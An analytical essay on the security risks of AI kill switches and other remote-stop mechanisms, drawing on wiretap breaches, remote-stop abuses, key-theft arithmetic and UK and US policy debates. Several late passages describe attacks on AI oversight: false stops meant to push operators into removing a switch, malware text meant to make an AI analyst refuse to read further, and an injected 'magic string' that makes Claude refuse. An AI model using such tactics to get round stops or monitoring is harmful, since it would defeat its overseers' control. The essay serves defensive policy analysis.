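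The exemption is also convenient for Nvidia. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that could show which country a chip was operating in. Such software may help honest buyers keep track of their chips, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

Nvidia had money at stake. After Washington restricted H20 exports in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and it was preparing to resume sales when Beijing summoned it. It needed to convince Chinese customers that its chips had no kill switch and Congress that requiring one would be a mistake. This is a reason to give little weight to the post's confident tone, particularly since the post doesn't estimate the risk or consider what a kill switch might prevent. Nvidia's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, though, and much of the argument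 predates the company's involvement.

### The proposers' side

Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms mostly deny that they are asking for another Clipper chip. The Center for a New American Security, whose 2024 proposal for chip licences is one of the best known, argued that governing AI through chips requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on mechanisms meant to let an AI developer prove certain facts to an outsider, such as how much computing power a training run used or where the chips were, without exposing the developer's data or trade secrets. This differs from Clipper because, if the chip reports only a total, a thief who intercepts the report learns nothing else.

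But O'Gara and colleagues also included mechanisms that enforce a policy, and privacy is not much of a defence for those, because a chip can keep its owner's data secret and still halt on a forged order. Their paper grew out of a workshop of specialists from several fields and presented many implementation problems as open research questions. That is more candid than Reber's certainty or a promise that the problem is solved, but it also means that nobody yet had a finished design to test. The cryptographers had asked for such a design before any legal duty was imposed, and that request is just as reasonable for remote stop switches.

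### The British amendment

Britain has debated a way to shut down AI without a special chip. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with eleven co-sponsors including two Conservatives, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the emergency shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, but would not itself have created a kill switch.

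For an emergency to exist, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". That meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI could have acted on its own or on somebody's instructions. Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House.

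Data-centre operators would have to prepare in advance. The regulations would require them to:

- have the technical infrastructure needed to comply with an order;
- provide secure communication channels for the minister to use;
- hold regular emergency exercises, so that they could receive an order safely and carry it out;
- report on the incident and take steps against a repeat before resuming operations.

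Failing to do any of this would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about to commit it, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. They would then have to give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

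The clause applied this court review only to the enforcement powers, not to the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed at once would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

The stop key in this scheme would be whatever data centre operators accepted as proof that an order came from the minister. An impostor on the secure channel might be able to trigger a false stop, and the infrastructure on site would be another target. The amendment did require the channels to be secure and the exercises to test safe receipt. It left everything else to later regulations, including how operators would authenticate an order and whether one official could send it alone. Much would depend on whether the "technical infrastructure" was a remote switch or a procedure for staff to follow. Staff following a procedure could at least telephone the ministry to check before shutting down a building.

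In the Commons debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the members who spoke before Sobel mentioned kill switches only as a danger in imported goods. None asked whether an attacker could misuse the one Sobel was proposing. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the American order, issued four days earlier, that had cut foreigners off from Fable 5. Her concern was Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers, which is about who lawfully controls a stop.

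The bill went to the Lords without the clause, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a new version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It covered any AI system deployed "on a substantial scale", extended the duties to the companies that deploy such systems, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Adding the penalties also introduced an error, because the later subsections moved down by one but their cross-references stayed the same. Read literally, the duty to give reasons and explain the right to go to court now referred to the list of penalties instead of the enforcement powers. Parliament could easily correct this, but it is a small example of how a safeguard can go wrong when attention is on the power itself.

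The UK government rejected the kill switch proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models there would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access in an emergency would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. According to the BBC, the proposal was unlikely to become law after the rejection, though it could still progress through Parliament.

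These objections concern whether a British kill switch would work, not whether anyone could hack it. They are convincing for an AI system running abroad, but weaker for one attacking British networks from a British data centre, where a local shutdown could help. Sobel had told the Commons that Greater London was Europe's largest data-centre market.

The government supported some stop powers. A week earlier, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) had included its own proposal for "vendor-related directions". The Secretary of State could order organisations that provide essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's goods or services if they posed a risk to national security. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI service, though an order would stop only that organisation's use and leave the model running for everyone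 else. The minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal the order's existence. Such secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to catch, as it did with the order to Apple.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment the government tabled on 19 October to help officials understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. The power could cover a foreign developer simply because a British energy company used its model.

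Inspection and testing might reveal that a model is dangerous, but they don't stop it. They do cover companies abroad, where the government had said a British kill switch would fail. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His statement fits the government's view that acting alone would achieve little, but it does not settle what a government should be able to do if a system running on its own territory gets out of control.

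## How often have reserved mechanisms been reached by outsiders?

Since 2004, outsiders have reached several systems that carry out wiretaps or store their results, and they have triggered remote stops at least three times. These cases show how intruders got in, but they can't give a breach rate because nobody has counted the mechanisms that outsiders never reached. No intruder in these cases is known to have stolen a master key, which is the breach the cryptographers feared most.

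### Wiretap systems and surveillance records

The clearest case is the tapping of about 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone Greece network, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from depositions to a Greek parliamentary committee and from technical documents. Greek police who wanted a wiretap had to take a warrant to the phone company, whose Ericsson exchanges could then copy a call to a second line. Ericsson also sold a separate program for recording warrants, and an audit comparing those warrants with the active taps would expose any unauthorized tap.

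A routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the function for tapping calls on Vodafone's network, even though Vodafone hadn't bought the program normally used to notice illegal taps.

In August 2004, intruders planted software that switched on the copying function directly and hid itself from Vodafone's technicians. In January 2005, the intruders' own update stopped some text messages from arriving and set off automatic fault reports, which led to the software's discovery. Ericsson told Vodafone about it on 4 March, seven months after its installation, though Abelson and colleagues put the tapping at ten months. Vodafone removed the software within days, which probably warned the intruders, and later lost access logs and visitor books that might have identified them. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible or how many calls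 the intruders had recorded.

The wiretap function spared these intruders the work of building a tap, but they got in by other means. They might have managed without it, since they were skilled enough to alter 29 blocks of the exchange's code and write the equivalent of 6,500 lines of their own. The closest parallel in AI would be a chip that arrives with a dormant halt function, which the owner never asked for and doesn't monitor.

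The intrusion into Google involved records of surveillance rather than the means of carrying it out. Google disclosed in 2010 that hackers had stolen source code and targeted the email accounts of Chinese activists. Three years later, current and former American officials revealed that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about surveillance targets, including court orders (The Japan Times, 2013). The officials thought the hackers wanted to learn which Chinese agents the Americans had identified. A former official quoted in Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* said that agents who knew they were under investigation could destroy information and get people out of the country. It was unclear how much the hackers had learned, and the Chinese embassy said it had seen no proof of the allegations.

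Abelson and colleagues used this case to argue that a police back door into a social network would be open to attack. The case is good evidence that spies want lists of surveillance targets, but any company that answers court orders has to keep such a list, whether or not it has built special access for the police.

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen devices that encrypt traffic between offices. From 2008, these devices included a random-number generator that the NSA had designed. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator relied on a fixed value called Q, and Microsoft researchers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose Q could also hold a matching secret and use it to decrypt the traffic.

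*Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (Bloomberg, 2021) cites four people who said the Pentagon, a major customer, had made the generator a condition of some future contracts. Juniper used its own Q instead of the one the NSA recommended, and the company has never explained how it generated it. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone was ever "authorised" or able to read the traffic.

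In 2012, intruders broke into Juniper's network and replaced Q with their own value. Bloomberg identified them as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but took them for attempts to steal trade secrets, and it kept distributing the altered software until December 2015. It then told customers they had no way to know whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. By 2021, no victim besides Juniper had been publicly identified.

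In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) said that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by the generator. That may well be true of the break-in, but it is much less convincing about what happened next, because the generator's design let the intruders decrypt customers' traffic by changing a single value. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it would have revealed the change. Adding a back door to a product without one usually takes larger changes, which reviewers are more likely to spot.

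The intruders didn't need Juniper's secret, if there was one, because they had replaced the constant in Juniper's code with their own. A remote stop has the same weakness, because an intruder who can replace the public key stored in a machine doesn't need to steal the private one.

The largest known case involved Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government ties to the Chinese state. A 1994 law requires American carriers to build in a way to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers entered at least nine American telecommunications companies and dozens abroad, and breached several of the American companies' "lawful intercept" systems, which hold police wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

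The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) is more cautious, stating only that the hackers may have targeted the wiretap systems. It notes that officials had not disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems they targeted. A US government statement from November 2024, quoted by SecureWorld (2024), confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and some information covered by court orders. They had been inside the companies' networks for "months or longer".

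None of this shows that Salt Typhoon switched on its own wiretaps, as the intruders in Greece did. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official described the intercept systems as one of several targets. Carriers would keep call records for billing even if no law required them to provide wiretaps. The case is therefore strong evidence that a capable state will look for wiretap systems, but weak evidence that it got in through them.

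In 2026 intruders reached the FBI's records. On 17 February the bureau began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders had got past the FBI's controls through a vendor to a commercial internet provider. The system held the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders, which record whom a person calls but not what they talk about.

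*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites two sources who said that a breach of an FBI system probably exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. Officials suspected a link to China, although the Justice Department's notice to Congress named no culprit. On 23 March the department classed the breach as a "major incident", meaning one that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other American interests, or that exposes a significant amount of personal data.

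Intruders also reach government systems that have nothing to do with exceptional access. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* reported that hackers spent years inside the federal courts' computer system and searched specifically for sealed records. In November 2026 the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of the national crime database that it runs for the police (Associated Press, in SecurityWeek's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026)). These cases suggest that the surveillance systems were at risk mainly because they were valuable and sat on ordinary government networks. A government department that held a stop key would probably keep it on similar networks, exposing it to the same risk.

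### Remote stops

Outsiders have triggered stops too, though the public record is thinner. In 2010, more than 100 customers of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horn wouldn't stop. The dealership had fitted about 1,100 customers' cars with a device that let staff disable the ignition or sound the horn when a buyer fell behind on payments. Wired reported at the time that, according to police allegations, an employee who had been laid off and whose account had been closed logged in through a colleague's account and worked down the customer list.

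The dealership ended the trouble after about five days by resetting every employee's password. The police then used the system's logs to trace the suspect. Customers missed work and paid for tow trucks, but the device couldn't stop a moving car, so nobody lost power on the road. The man needed a working login but no technical skill. Many of the stops AI companies now use also depend on staff accounts.

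In May 2014, owners of iPhones, iPads and Macs, most of them in Australia, found their devices locked and a message demanding up to about $100. The extortionists had used Apple's anti-theft feature, which lets an owner lock a lost device remotely. Apple said nobody had breached its servers. The extortionists had most likely obtained passwords that people had also used on other websites. Owners who had already set a passcode could unlock their devices, but some of the others had to erase theirs. Nobody published a count of the victims. The next month, Russian police announced the arrest of two people over a similar scheme.

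The third case is from Poland, where saboteurs stopped about twenty trains in August 2023 by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal. The old radio system didn't check who had sent the signal, so they didn't need to steal a key. Engineers had left it open because any railway worker who sees danger on the line must be able to stop a train at once. Nobody was hurt, and the trains were running again within hours. Police arrested two men.

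The largest deployment of remote stops so far, the anti-theft function on smartphones, contrasts with these three cases. Minnesota passed a law requiring the function in May 2014, and California followed in August. Both laws applied to phones made from July 2015 onwards. In California, the phone must prompt its owner to turn the function on during set-up, and the lock must survive a factory reset but be reversible by the rightful owner. Police generally need a court order to use the function to cut off someone's service. Manufacturers didn't make special models for the two states, so the feature soon reached hundreds of millions of phones.

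Theft fell, at least at first. Officials reported that in the twelve months after Apple introduced its version in September 2013, iPhone thefts fell by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco, and smartphone theft in London fell by half. Consumer Reports estimated that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. All these figures are from before the laws took effect, so they are evidence for the feature but not for making it compulsory. The effect may not have lasted everywhere. London police counted around 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, and gangs had shipped many of them abroad.

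No authority publishes figures on abuse. The known cases include the 2014 extortion and another wave of locked Macs in 2017. In 2012, hackers also tricked Apple's support staff into letting them into a journalist's account, then wiped his phone, tablet and laptop. Even if the true total were as high as 100,000 victims among 500 million phones, that would be only one owner in 5,000.

The phones have this fairly good record partly because each owner holds a separate stop key, the password to their own account. A thief who gets one password can lock only that person's devices. There is no public report of an outsider locking phones in bulk through a manufacturer's central systems, although those systems carry the lock commands. The record is encouraging for stops that each owner chooses and controls, but it provides little evidence about a single key for every AI chip, which would be a different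 design.

### What a list of breaches can prove

Any list of known cases makes reserved mechanisms look more fragile than they are, because only the break-ins make the news. But secrecy has the opposite effect. Juniper distributed altered software for three years before anyone noticed, and the public learned about Google's surveillance database three years after the company disclosed the hack. Some breaches have probably never come to light, and nobody knows which of these two effects is larger.

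One way to avoid this problem is to examine every member of a group, whether or not it has been in the news. According to Abelson and colleagues, the NSA once tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted. Newsworthiness played no part in selecting the switches, but the NSA was looking for flaws, not break-ins, and many flaws are never exploited.

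Estimating how often American wiretap systems are breached requires knowing how many systems there are and how long they have been in service, as well as how many were breached. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 carriers have each run such a system for twenty years, and that Salt Typhoon breached five of them. That makes five known breaches in 2,000 system-years, or one per 400. With 1,000 carriers and the same five breaches, the rate would be one per 4,000.

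The best-known example of a key with a clean record is the root signing key of the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since July 2010 this key has been the starting point of a chain of signatures that lets a computer check that an address is genuine. Someone who stole it could help to send people to false websites. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages the system, keeps the key offline at two guarded sites, requires several people to be present whenever it is used, and uses it about four times a year in ceremonies that it streams online. No theft has become publicly known in more than sixteen years.

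This record disproves the idea that attackers quickly reach every valuable key, but it is weak evidence about the odds of theft. A key with a 17 per cent chance of theft each year would still go sixteen years without being stolen about one time in twenty. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 per cent with the same confidence, from the record alone, would take about 300 years without a theft, such as ten years each for thirty similar keys. There are good reasons to think the root key's annual risk is much lower than 17 per cent, but they come from knowing how ICANN guards it.

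The root key is also a selective example. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' public keys, did similar work but was breached in 2011. The intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, one of which helped someone spy on around 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. The company went bankrupt within weeks. DigiNotar's signing systems were reachable from its office network, while ICANN's key is offline, so the difference in their records probably reflects their precautions more than anything about signing keys in general.

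### How risk builds up over time

Although the record doesn't supply a breach rate, the earlier sum for a 1 per cent annual risk works for any other rate too. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders reach a particular holder's key in a given year, *n* the number of holders, and *T* the number of years. One holder gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All the holders get through all the years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ, because there are *n* × *T* separate chances for something to go wrong. So the chance of at least one breach is

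1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ

Over ten years, this gives:

| Annual chance per holder | 1 holder | 20 holders | 200 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of holders matters as much as how well each one is protected. Two hundred holders carry almost the same overall risk as twenty, even if each of the two hundred is ten times as careful. This is why the cryptographers worried so much about giving thousands of police forces access, and it is a good reason to limit how many people can stop an AI system.

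The formula assumes that breaching any one holder is enough to do the damage. This is true if each holder has a full copy of the key, but not if several must cooperate. The formula also counts a breach that stops one company's machines the same as one that stops everyone's.

The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, but Salt Typhoon's were not, since one group entered many carriers in a single campaign. If twenty holders all use the same software, so that they are either all breached or all safe, the chance of a breach within ten years with *p* at 1 per cent falls from 87 per cent to 10 per cent, but a breach would hit all twenty at once.

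The value of *p* is also unknown. If there is an even chance that it is 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent for all twenty holders, depending on how good their shared design is, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one breach in ten years falls from 87 per cent to about 58 per cent. In reality, *p* also changes from year to year as attackers improve or holders become careless.

Replacing a key makes any stolen copy of the old one useless. Suppose a single holder has a 1 per cent risk each year that a thief copies its key unnoticed. If the holder never replaces the key, there is about a 10 per cent chance after ten years that a thief has a working copy. If the holder replaces it every year, that chance never rises above about 1 per cent. The chance of a theft at some point in the decade is still about 10 per cent, and a thief who acts quickly can do harm before the next replacement.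 Replacement also doesn't stop an intruder who is still inside the system and can copy the new key, or one who has found a way to act without a key, as in Greece.

Replacing keys has risks of its own, which is why organisations put it off. ICANN replaced the root key for the first time in October 2018, a year later than planned, after finding that some network operators weren't ready and might lose service. Microsoft stopped manually replacing one type of signing key in 2021 after a replacement contributed to an outage. In 2023, hackers used a stolen 2016 key of that type to get into email accounts at 22 organisations, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board.

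Replacing the key for a remote stop means updating every machine to accept the new key and reject the old one. Abelson and colleagues raised this problem about police keys built into phones, and pointed out that some well-known malware had relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies. A data centre can update its software in an afternoon, but it can't change a public key fixed in a chip's circuits. A stolen copy of the matching private key would keep working until the owner replaced the chip.

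## What does an attacker gain from a stop that differs from a decryption key?

Unlike a stolen decryption key, a stolen stop key gives the thief no information, but it lets the thief deprive other people of a service. At first sight, the stop key does much less harm.

An attacker who steals a decryption key can read traffic stored long before the theft, unless forward secrecy protected it. A stolen stop key lets the attacker halt a data centre, but this doesn't undo results the centre has already produced, apart from any unsaved work.

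Decryption can also go unnoticed, because reading a copy of a message leaves the original untouched. A thief could therefore use a stolen key for months, whereas customers notice a halted service within minutes. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day.

Disclosure is also permanent, while a halted machine can usually restart. But even an orderly restart can be slow. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported an 18-day gap between the stop and the restart, although nothing was broken. A select group of government-approved organisations got Mythos 5 back before Fable 5 returned. After a malicious stop, engineers would also have to find out how the intruder got in, or risk a second stop as soon as they restarted.

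Victims notice a stolen stop key only when somebody uses it, so a thief could copy one and keep it for years. The other contrasts have exceptions too, and some can cause large losses.

### When the machines don't come back

A stop is reversible only if the machines can still accept an order to resume. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed a permission-to-run design in which the machines might be unable to accept one. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits, and the chip would stop if their usage allowances ran out. To top up its allowance, a circuit would send a random number to the licence issuer, which would sign it with a private key. The circuit would check the signature against a public key built into the chip.

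A thief who stole the private key in this design could issue licences to run chips that the authorities wanted stopped, but couldn't use the key to halt any chips. To halt the chips for good, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key. Nobody could then sign new licences, and nobody could move the chips to a new key, because the public key is part of their circuitry. Petrie lists this attack and sensibly recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

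O'Gara and colleagues describe a more violent mechanism, a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface that stored electricity could ignite. It is meant to destroy the chip if someone physically tampers with it, not to respond to a remote command. But if software could activate the trigger, an intruder might be able to set it off remotely, so a careful designer would isolate the trigger from software.

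The difference in cost is large. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) that each rent for $3 an hour and cost $30,000 to buy.

| What happens to the fleet | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| It stands idle for 48 hours | 100,000 × 48 × $3 | $14.4 million |
| It repeats three hours of unsaved work | 100,000 × 3 × $3 | $0.9 million |
| It runs 2% slower for a year | 100,000 × 2% × 8,760 × $3 | $52.6 million |
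| It never works again | 100,000 × $30,000 | $3 billion |

Permanent disablement costs about 208 times as much as the two-day stop. A reversible stop would have to last 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months, for the lost computing to cost as much as permanent disablement.

The $3 billion is the price of new chips, and the old ones would be worth less. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts around three years, so a fleet halfway through its life might be worth $1.5 billion. But if replacements took six months to arrive, the company would also lose $1.3 billion in rent, before subtracting what it saved on electricity.

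The owner first needs to know whether anyone could make a proposed kill switch's effect permanent, because shortening an ordinary stop from two days to one would save $7.2 million, while ruling out a permanent stop would remove a possible loss of billions.

### Stops that are timed or disguised

A short stop can do lasting harm if it comes at the right moment. Companies use AI to watch for intruders, and OpenAI uses it to watch its own agents. Halting a monitor for two hours would waste little computing, but a thief could copy confidential files in that time, and restarting the monitor wouldn't get them back. The loss of availability would have led to a loss of confidentiality as permanent as one caused by a stolen decryption key.

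Attackers already try something similar without a key. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes malware that begins with text apparently meant to make an AI analyst refuse to read further. Conventional scanners can still catch the malware.

A stop can also be partial. Ansari treats remotely slowing a chip and remotely disabling it as variants of the off-switch. On the figures above, the owner would lose more from a 2 per cent slowdown lasting over 100 days than from the 48-hour stop. An attacker could also interrupt only one customer's work. The owner would see that something was wrong, but might spend weeks blaming the software or the cooling.

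Ordinary faults are frequent enough that an attacker could disguise a deliberate stop as one. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. No public information had confirmed whether the failures shared a cause.

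Those reports show that millions of people can notice a stoppage at once while nobody outside the companies can tell what caused it, though they contain no evidence of sabotage. A permission-to-run design would make the cause harder to identify, because a chip that has lost its licence through an attack behaves just like one that has lost it through a network fault.

### Extortion by threat alone

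An extortionist may never have to use the key. Suppose the fleet's owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a threat is genuine. The expected cost of refusing to pay is $1.44 million if the worst that could happen is a 48-hour stop, and $300 million if it is permanent disablement. A threat that is probably a bluff could therefore still be worth a lot of money, and briefly halting a few machines would make it much more believable.

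These figures apply only if paying would end the extortion, which is doubtful because the extortionist would still have the key. The owner would do better to replace the key, if the hardware allows it.

Someone who steals a decryption key can make threats too, typically to publish the data they have decrypted. Replacing the key doesn't protect data the thief has already copied. So a threat to stop a system is easier to defuse than a threat to publish data if the keys can be replaced, and may be worse if they can't.

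An attacker might demand political concessions as well as money. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because it concentrates leverage in a way many states would find unacceptable. A hostile government that stole the power to disable systems would have the same leverage as the government that built it. It could also use that leverage in private, so the public might never learn of the breach.

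### One command, many sites

In the cost example, halting ten fleets costs ten times as much as halting one. The real cost would probably be higher, because customers can move urgent work to another data centre when one fails, but not if the same command has stopped them all.

The electricity grid could suffer as well. Anderson and Fuloria had worried about households losing power if someone misused the remote switch in smart meters. *Remote control of smart meters* (2012) simulated the effect of remote switching on the grid itself, and one scenario disturbed the grid's frequency to try to cause a blackout. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013) reported similar concerns about an attacker who switched meters on and off in a controlled way.

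There are far fewer data centres than homes, but each uses much more power. If an accelerator and its cooling draw a kilowatt, the fleet in the example draws 100 megawatts, and ten such fleets draw a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces. A command that stopped all ten in the same second would leave the grid with a gigawatt of excess supply. Whether that caused a blackout would depend on the grid and its reserves. The two papers were about meters, so they don't establish whether stopping data centres would cause one.

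*Delay Makes a Difference* considered delay as a countermeasure. Staggering an AI shutdown over an hour would spare the grid and give people time to cancel a false order, but it would also give a dangerous AI system another hour. A utility can easily wait that long to move a customer to a prepayment tariff, whereas the case for an AI kill switch usually depends on speed.

Having many different AI chip designs is another possible defence. O'Gara and colleagues argue that an attacker who defeated one design could still attack only a fraction of the chips. This protection would disappear if a regulator made every design accept the same key.

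### The people who depend on the service

The figures so far cover only the owner's losses. If ten million people relied on the fleet, their combined losses from a two-day stop would exceed the $14.4 million once the average loss passed $1.44, which is a few minutes' pay for many office workers. They would exceed the $3 billion if the average were above $300. Ten million is a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic described its suspended product as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

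For some users, a stop could cause harm that can't be measured in money. NVIDIA says its processors are in CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. If a scanner stops, the patient may have to wait for a diagnosis. If a car's processor stops while the car is moving, people could die, even if a resume command is sent a minute later.

But that list covers Nvidia's processors in general, while the proposals in Congress concerned export-controlled AI chips. A scanner or a car probably contains a smaller processor that such a rule wouldn't cover. A stop confined to large accelerators would affect these machines only if they sent some of their work to a data centre. The list is therefore a much better argument for keeping a kill switch narrow than for having none.

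A cruder stop could do more damage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging an entire data centre would also cut off any important non-AI computing there, so it recommends housing AI and non-AI computing separately. Otherwise, shutting down an AI model might also take down the records system of a hospital that had never used the model.

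The June suspension gave companies some idea of how to prepare for a shutdown. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* called it the first real activation of an AI kill switch. It told chief information officers to pay for backup options and warned that going back to an older model from the same provider is rarely enough to keep critical work going. Gartner sells advice on problems like this, so it may be overstating the risk, but the warning is plausible because software tested with one model may not work with another.

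Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* gave similar advice. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggested mixing the newest models with older ones and open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, or dividing the work between cloud services and a company's own computers. Joanna Chen, head of security at Dashlane, recommended building systems in which staff can swap models. Companies evidently still needed to plan in October, when McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world.

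This advice works fairly well against a stop aimed at one model or one provider, as in June. It would have been less useful on 3 September, when a customer who switched from ChatGPT to Claude or Grok might have found that service failing too. It would be less useful still against a stop built into the chips, because rival models often run on the same kind of accelerator, and a company's own backup computers might too. A broad stop would do companies the most harm and would also take away most of their alternatives.

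### What a stop adds to other attacks

An attacker doesn't need a kill switch to take an AI service offline. Criminals can flood it with traffic, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom, or damage its power supply. Accidents also cause outages. The routing error on 3 September kept some people out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for about 34 minutes, and Xinhua reported that some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours.

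A kill switch adds only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done without it. Suppose an intruder with full control of a company's network could keep the example fleet down for 40 hours by other means, and for 48 hours with the switch. The switch would then account for eight hours of downtime and $2.4 million of the $14.4 million in harm. An intruder who can already turn off a company's servers gains very little from a switch that turns off the same servers.

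A key that can stop AI systems at many companies could be very well protected and still be by far the easiest way to stop them all. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each of ten companies, and the break-ins are independent. The chance of breaking into all ten is one in ten billion. If one key could stop the systems at all ten, and the chance of stealing it were one in a thousand, stealing the key would be ten million times more likely than breaking into every company. Real break-ins aren't independent, as Salt Typhoon's campaign against telephone carriers showed, so the true ratio would be smaller, but it could still be large.

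Permission-to-run designs also give attackers a new target, the supply of licences. An intruder who could block that supply wouldn't have to steal a key. One of Petrie's security goals was that nobody should be able to use the circuits to block legitimate work. Petrie suggested licences that last for days, so that operators would have time to restore a broken connection. If necessary, operators could use satellite links or carry the licences in on a storage device.

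This protection doesn't cover a site that loses both its power and its connection, because in Petrie's main design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched on. The site would need new licences before it could restart, however many days the old ones had left. Storms and earthquakes can easily cause both failures at once, so this would be a problem even without an attacker.

### How false stops lead operators to disconnect the switch

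Repeated false stops do less visible damage by giving staff good reason to look for a way around the switch. If a switch wrongly halted a company's systems twice a year and a real emergency occurred once in ten years, staff would see twenty false stops for each genuine one. If they found a way around the switch, it might not work when they needed it.

An attacker who can trigger a kill switch could use false stops to provoke the operator into removing it, and a stolen decryption key offers no comparable opportunity. Someone who wanted a dangerous AI system to keep running might begin with a few easy false stops, wait for the operator to lose patience, and act once the switch was gone.

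An attacker might not need the stop key. If OpenAI achieves the autonomous shutdowns that Axios reported it wants, an outsider could try to provoke one by making harmless activity look dangerous. Keeping a person in the process would prevent some of these false stops but delay genuine ones.

How easily operators can disconnect a stop depends on where it is. An administrator can remove a software policy in minutes. Disabling Petrie's design would require defeating most of the thousands of circuits in each chip without damaging the chip, so buyers who distrusted it would be more likely to look for chips without it or lobby for its repeal.

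In a small case from 2026, a string of text that Anthropic had published made its Claude models break off a response. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that the string was meant to let developers check that their software could handle a refusal. But anyone who could put the string where Claude would read it could cause a refusal too. If the software kept it in its record of the conversation, later requests would also fail until someone removed the string.

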